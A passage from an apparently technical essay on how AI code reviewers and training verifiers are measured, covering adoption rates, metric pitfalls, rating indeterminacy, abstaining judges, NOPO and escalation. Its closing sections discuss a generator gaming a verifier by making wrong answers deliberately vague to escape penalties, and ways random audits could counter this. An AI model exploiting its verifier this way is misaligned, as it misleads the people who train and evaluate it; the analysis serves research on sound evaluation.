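Company figures vary just as widely. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at the appliance maker Beko, where developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites an estimate of about 40% for a Google tool that checks code against the company's written guidelines.

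Both studies that compared AI and human reviewers found that developers acted on human comments far more often. Comment quality probably explains some of the gap, but a colleague can also insist on a change or withhold approval. Volume may matter too. Developers addressed 12.8% of comments from the most widely used of the older tools when they had requested the review, and 6.8% when it ran automatically.

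Lin and colleagues come closest to measuring how often the comments are wrong. Developers rejected 56.3% of the CodeRabbit comments they studied. About 24% of all the comments flagged problems that did not exist, and another 8% were redundant or out of scope. A further 24% made a valid point that conflicted with what the developer intended or preferred. In one case, CodeRabbit asked for error handling in a prototype whose author had left it out on purpose.

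These shares probably don't hold for comments in general, because only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments in these projects received a reply, and developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree. Still, between 2023 and 2025, invalid comments became a smaller share of the rejections, while deliberate design choices became a larger one. A more capable reviewer can make fewer technical mistakes, but it still has to guess at intentions that nobody wrote down.

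### Why an accepted comment may not be a correct one

Developers often leave correct comments unadopted. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI proposals that someone had responded to. In 28.7% of cases the proposal was incorrect, but in 24.0% the developer had made a different fix, which suggests the problem was real. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions still marked unresolved and found that the developer had accepted the advice in 114.

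Developers can also misjudge a comment. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled dismissing comments that turned out, after an hour of investigation, to be right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to rate comments also found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. When a busy developer dismisses a correct comment after a quick look, it is counted as a false alarm in the statistics.

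The opposite error occurs when a developer accepts a bad comment. Farrag tested the fixes that models proposed for programs they had wrongly rejected. After Farrag excluded programs later found to be defective, 29% of these fixes failed the tests or did not run. A developer who applied one would have broken working code, and an adoption study would have counted the comment as a success. Most of the other fixes would have been harmless but unnecessary edits, which the study would also have counted as successes.

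The adoption rate will be an even weaker measure of correctness as coding agents take over responding to review comments. OpenHands, a company that makes such agents, offers a command that reads the comments, changes the code and repeats until every check passes. If an agent acts on every comment, the adoption rate approaches 100% whether or not the comments are right.

User reactions are no more reliable. OpenAI reports that more than 80% of reactions to its Codex reviewer's comments are positive, but *HalluJudge* (2026) cites earlier work in which only about 5% of comments received any explicit feedback. If Codex users respond at a similar rate, the 80% comes from a small group who chose to respond.

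A company's metrics can also favour a permissive default, depending on how they score a reviewer that makes no suggestions. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) describes how OpenHands evaluates its own review bot. An AI judge lists the suggestions on each pull request and decides whether the merged code reflects them. Precision is the share of the bot's suggestions that developers incorporated, and a pull request with no suggestions scores 100%. Suppose the bot makes one suggestion on each of 20 pull requests, developers incorporate half of those suggestions, and the bot makes none on 80 other pull requests. Its precision on actual suggestions is 50%, but the average over all 100 pull requests is 90%, and a bot that never commented would score 100%.

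OpenHands defines recall as the bot's share of all incorporated suggestions, including those by humans, so a bug that neither the bot nor a human noticed doesn't lower it. Such bugs don't affect the adoption rates in the table either. A reviewer can raise its adoption rate by commenting only when it is certain. A team that tunes its reviewer for adoption will therefore tend to make the default more permissive, and the figures will not show the extra bugs that get through.

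High adoption can also come from minor comments. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI reviews helped expert developers find more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones, and saved them no time.

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45.2% of pull requests reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. They attribute the difference partly to noisy AI comments, but they identified useful comments largely by keywords and did not measure comment quality in the merged pull requests. The difference may also arise because projects leave their least promising pull requests to AI reviewers.

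Bugs that surface after merging would be a better measure, because they include those that no reviewer reported. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer merged pull requests at OpenAI now need follow-up fixes. They give no figures, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the reviewer rather than from better code generation.

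## Can a verifier avoid falling back on a default?

Developers can make unclear cases rarer by agreeing on criteria in advance or rechecking rejected answers, but some will remain. For those, a verifier can return a third verdict or pass the case to another verifier or a person. Developers can also train only on the verdicts they trust, or correct for a verifier's known bias.

### Allowing more than one reasonable label

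A rater who must choose "yes" or "no" may think both are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They propose asking raters for every label they consider reasonable, called a response set, instead of forcing a single choice.

Suppose 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic. Forty consider only "yes" reasonable, 30 only "no", and 30 both. If the last group splits evenly when forced to choose, "yes" wins by 55 to 45. If they all choose "no", then "no" wins by 60 to 40, although nobody's view of the comment has changed. In both cases the response sets show that 70 people consider "yes" reasonable and 60 consider "no" reasonable.

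Forced choices can therefore make a good judge look bad. Suppose the 30 people split evenly, and researchers ask two AI judges about the comment many times. Judge A gives the same response sets as the people but picks "no" whenever both labels seem reasonable. Judge B never considers both labels reasonable and answers "yes" 55% of the time. B matches the people's forced choices exactly, and A does not. But if a moderator wants to hide any comment that at least 60% of raters could reasonably call toxic, the moderator would make the same decision using A's response sets as using the people's, but would leave the comment up using B's.

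Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't be used to work out a rater's response set, meaning all the labels the rater thinks fit, unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several fit. They also compared eight models as judges on 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small second to last when scored against forced choices. When scored against response sets, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude was 30% worse at matching people's decisions. The published version covers nine models and reports shortfalls of up to 31%.

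The people in these datasets had given only forced choices, so the researchers repeated the analysis under a range of assumptions about how often people would have accepted both labels. The researchers could measure this rate directly for the judge models, and it varied widely. When rating the fluency of summaries, some models that chose the negative label also considered the positive one reasonable 10% of the time, while others did so 53% of the time.

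The simplest remedy is a "maybe" option, with an instruction to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. Where that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets, in which raters select every label they consider reasonable, though this may take more effort. If forced-choice ratings already exist, collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items recovers most of the benefit.

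### Judges rarely use a third option

Giving a judge a third verdict makes no difference if the judge never uses it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, asked five judges to make 1,225 yes-or-no decisions about chemistry answers and health advice. Three were language models, and two were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing an explanation. The judges could also answer "cannot assess" when the evidence was insufficient, though the instructions told them to use this option "rarely". None ever used it, although they were wrong 19% to 30% of the time, depending on the judge and dataset.

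On seven other datasets, most of which used rating scales, the option read "Cannot assess / not applicable". Each judge chose it 12 to 36 times in more than 3,400 decisions. About 60% of these choices concerned one criterion, whether a chatbot had recovered from its errors, in conversations where it may not have made any. Human raters often marked that criterion as not applicable too. The judges seem to have used the option mainly when a criterion did not fit, and rarely because they were unsure. The two options came with different instructions and data, so the comparison cannot show whether their wording caused the difference in how judges used them.

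One judge's probabilities could still be used to detect unclear cases. Across 8,392 decisions about chemistry answers, the decision model Jev was wrong 46% of the time when it gave "yes" a probability between 40% and 60%, but less than 10% of the time when the probability was below 10% or above 90%. A developer could therefore assign a third verdict whenever the probability falls within a set range, instead of asking the judge whether it can decide. This works only if the judge's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which is not true of many judges.

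### What training can do with an unclear answer

If the verifier marks an answer as unclear, the training software can drop it from the update, give it partial credit or send it to another verifier. The table compares the first two choices with a default verdict under GRPO. Each group has eight answers, one of them unclear.

| Treatment of the unclear answer | Its score when 2 others are right and 5 wrong | Its score when 6 others are right and 1 wrong |
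|---|---|---|
| Reject | −0.58 | −1.73 |
| Accept | +1.29 | +0.38 |
| Half credit | +0.44 | −0.90 |
| Drop | None | None |

Half credit isn't neutral, because it encourages unclear answers on hard questions, where half a point is above the group's average, and discourages them on easy ones.

Partial credit gives unclear answers the right average reward if it equals the share of them that are correct. If 30% are correct, a credit of 0.3 gives the same average reward as checking every unclear answer. Developers would have to check a sample to estimate that share, and check again as the generator changes. Correct unclear answers would still earn the same reward as wrong ones.

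Dropping answers requires no such estimate, and it worked well in *DAPO* for answers cut off at the length limit. But it discards whatever the generator could have learned from the dropped answers.

### Learning only from rejections

Some verifiers are reliable in only one direction. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* measured this asymmetry in several verifiers, using answers from Qwen3-4B before training.

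| Task | Verifier | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (CodeContests) | Public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | Checks of format and basic constraints | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| Mathematics (OlympiadBench) | The model checking its own answers | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The paper's method, NOPO, treats accepted answers as unlabelled. It never makes them more likely directly, but only makes rejected answers less likely. The strength of the push against a rejected answer is proportional to

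(c / G) × 2 / (1 + (p₀ / p)^β),

where c is the number of accepted answers in the group, G is the group's size, p is the probability that the model now gives the rejected answer, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a setting that controls how quickly the push fades.

With β at 1, the second factor is 1 when the answer is as likely as it was originally, and 0.2 when it is a ninth as likely, so the method gradually stops pushing against answers that have already become much less likely. The first factor is needed because making some answers less likely makes others more likely, and a rejection does not show which ones. If the verifier has accepted some answers in the group, some of the probability may go to them. If it has rejected them all, c is zero and the group has no effect on training.

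The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with 16 answers per question. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was correct. The 4-billion-parameter model solved an average of 46.9% of problems before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. NOPO beat the other training methods in nine of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was mathematics with the larger model, where the verifier caught only 9% of wrong answers, so NOPO had little to learn from.

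The advantage depends heavily on the number of attempts. These are the 4-billion-parameter model's results on CodeContests:

| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 16 attempts | Solved in 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

A user who gets one answer would be much better off with the GRPO model, even though GRPO training rewarded some wrong programs. On another programming benchmark, NOPO's single-attempt score was slightly below the untrained model's. NOPO keeps a wider range of solutions, but that helps only if something can pick out the correct one, and the verifier used in training can't do so reliably.

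A method that gives acceptances a small weight instead of none came second on average, at 50.7% for the smaller model. Much of NOPO's gain may therefore come from emphasising rejections, not from ignoring acceptances completely. NOPO would also work badly with a strict answer checker, because such a checker rejects many correct answers and NOPO would suppress them.

### Correcting for a known lean

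When a group of judges is too lenient, developers can change how they count its votes. Jain and colleagues found that their 14 judges of programming feedback did best together under a "minority veto", where four "invalid" votes were enough to reject a comment. They also fitted a regression that estimates each judge's error rates from a small set of human labels. The table shows the largest error in estimating what share of a generator's comments were valid.

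| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote, with 9.7% of verdicts missing | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote, after repairing most missing verdicts | 4.8 points |
| Minority veto, after the same repairs | 2.8 points |
| Regression, with five generators labelled by people | 1.2 points |

The veto is less sensitive to missing verdicts because it accepts comments by default. If all 14 judges vote, requiring four "invalid" votes to reject a comment is the same as requiring 11 "valid" votes to accept it. But if ten judges vote "valid", one votes "invalid" and three return nothing readable, the veto accepts the comment, while the 11-vote rule rejects it.

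The veto estimates averages much better than it judges individual comments. It accepted 95.5% of valid comments and caught 30.9% of invalid ones. Among 1,000 comments of which 75 are invalid, it would reject about 23 invalid and 42 valid ones. The total of 65 is close to the true 75 only because the false rejections nearly make up for the invalid comments it misses. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone had a higher Youden's J (0.37, compared with 0.26), but it would reject about 190 of the same 1,000 comments, giving a much worse estimate of the average. No voting rule could catch everything, because all 14 judges missed more than a quarter of the invalid comments.

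The regression works backwards from each judge's acceptance rate. If a share g of a generator's comments is valid, the earlier formula for the average reward also gives the share A that a judge accepts:

A = ρ+ + J × g, which rearranges to g = (A − ρ+) / J.

Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones. It accepts 94.4% of the comments from a generator whose comments are 92.5% valid, and 91.8% from one whose comments are 80% valid. The correction recovers the true difference in validity, but it also multiplies any error in the acceptance rate A by almost five, because J is only 0.21. Fitting the judges and generators together helps average out such errors.

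The correction depends on human labels. Without them, the largest error was 15.8 points. With one labelled generator, the regression matched the best voting rule. Labelling five of the six generators took about 200 hours of human work. The 1.2-point result may also look better than it is, because fitting used five generators and left only one for each test.

This correction does little for training. It assumes a judge's error rates are the same for every generator, but judges miss more errors as generators get stronger. Applying the same correction to every answer in a group also has no effect under GRPO, because it only shifts and rescales the rewards. The veto can change individual rewards, but it needs 14 judges for each answer.

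### Passing unclear cases on

A developer can also keep only the verdicts in which the judge is confident enough and send the other cases to a stronger verifier or a person. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) does this for judges that pick the better of two responses. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate, and the method looks for a confidence threshold above which the judge disagrees with the majority of human raters no more often than that.

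To set such a threshold, the developer needs a sample of cases with human labels. Suppose the developer wants to be 95% certain that the error rate is at most 10%. At a threshold of 0.9, the judge might keep 200 of the labelled cases and get 10 wrong, an error rate of 5%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is very likely below about 8%, so the threshold passes. At 0.8, the judge might keep 300 and get 24 wrong, an error rate of 8%. The true rate could then plausibly be about 11%, which is over the limit, so the developer stays with 0.9.

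*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has a judge search the web and try again when it is uncertain whether an answer is correct. If it is still uncertain, it abstains and flags the case for human review. The researchers did not carry out these reviews, so the flagged cases drop out of the evaluation.

A judge can meet an overall error guarantee while strongly favouring one verdict. On the programming comments that Jain and colleagues studied, a judge that confidently accepted everything would meet a 10% target while catching no invalid comments. The guarantee also applies only to cases like those in the labelled sample, so developers would need fresh labels as training changes the generator's answers.

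Escalating to a second verifier improves accuracy only if the second is right where the first is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch calculated what would happen if their decision models passed uncertain cases to a language model. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, accuracy was at most 2.7 percentage points higher than that of the best single judge. When they used more expensive models as the second judge, no combination beat the best single judge at either price level by more than 1.7 points.

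The judges made too many of the same mistakes. On the 84 errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% if their errors were independent. Confident errors never reach the second judge, and it would usually have repeated them.

Escalation did save money, and on most of the nine datasets a combination that matched the best language-model judge cost less than half as much. To improve accuracy, the second check probably needs different evidence, which could come from running the program, inspecting the saved file or asking someone who knows what the user intended.

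Human review is hard to use throughout training because of the volume of work. If a run samples 500,000 answers and 5% are unclear, people would have to review 25,000.

### Can a generator hide in the unclear cases?

A verifier that withholds its verdict still affects what the generator learns. If training drops unclear answers, a wrong answer avoids a penalty by being unclear. In the earlier group of two right answers, five wrong ones and one unclear one, each clear wrong answer scores −0.63 after the unclear one is dropped, and the unclear one gets no score.

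A generator would then gain from being clear only when its answer is more likely to be right than the average clear answer to the same question. If it makes its weaker answers vague, the average for the remaining clear ones rises, and it starts to gain from making some of those vague too. This resembles Grossman's unravelling in reverse, with more answers becoming vague until only the most certain are still clear. It could happen only if the generator can control how clear it is and has some sense of which answers are likely to be right.

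The studies of response sets and of the "cannot assess" option did not train generators, so they don't test this objection. NOPO is indirect evidence, because a wrong answer that passes its checks receives neither reward nor penalty. The trained models still got better at finding correct solutions in many attempts, but the main results don't show whether wrong answers that pass the checks became more common. The experiments with "I don't know" show that generators can learn to avoid a penalty by not answering, sometimes within ten training steps.

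Random checks could remove the advantage of being unclear. Suppose people review one unclear answer in 20, chosen at random, and training drops the other 19. If each reviewed answer counts 20 times as much in the update, unclear answers have the same average effect as if people had reviewed all of them. Training would be noisier, though, because a few reviewed answers would cause very large updates. A smaller multiplier would make training steadier but leave some advantage to being unclear.

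This only works if the reviewer can settle the case. If a question allows two conventions and the answer key accepts only one, a reviewer who follows the key will wrongly reject answers that use the other, just as the verifier did. Developers would have to accept both answers, rewrite the question or remove it.
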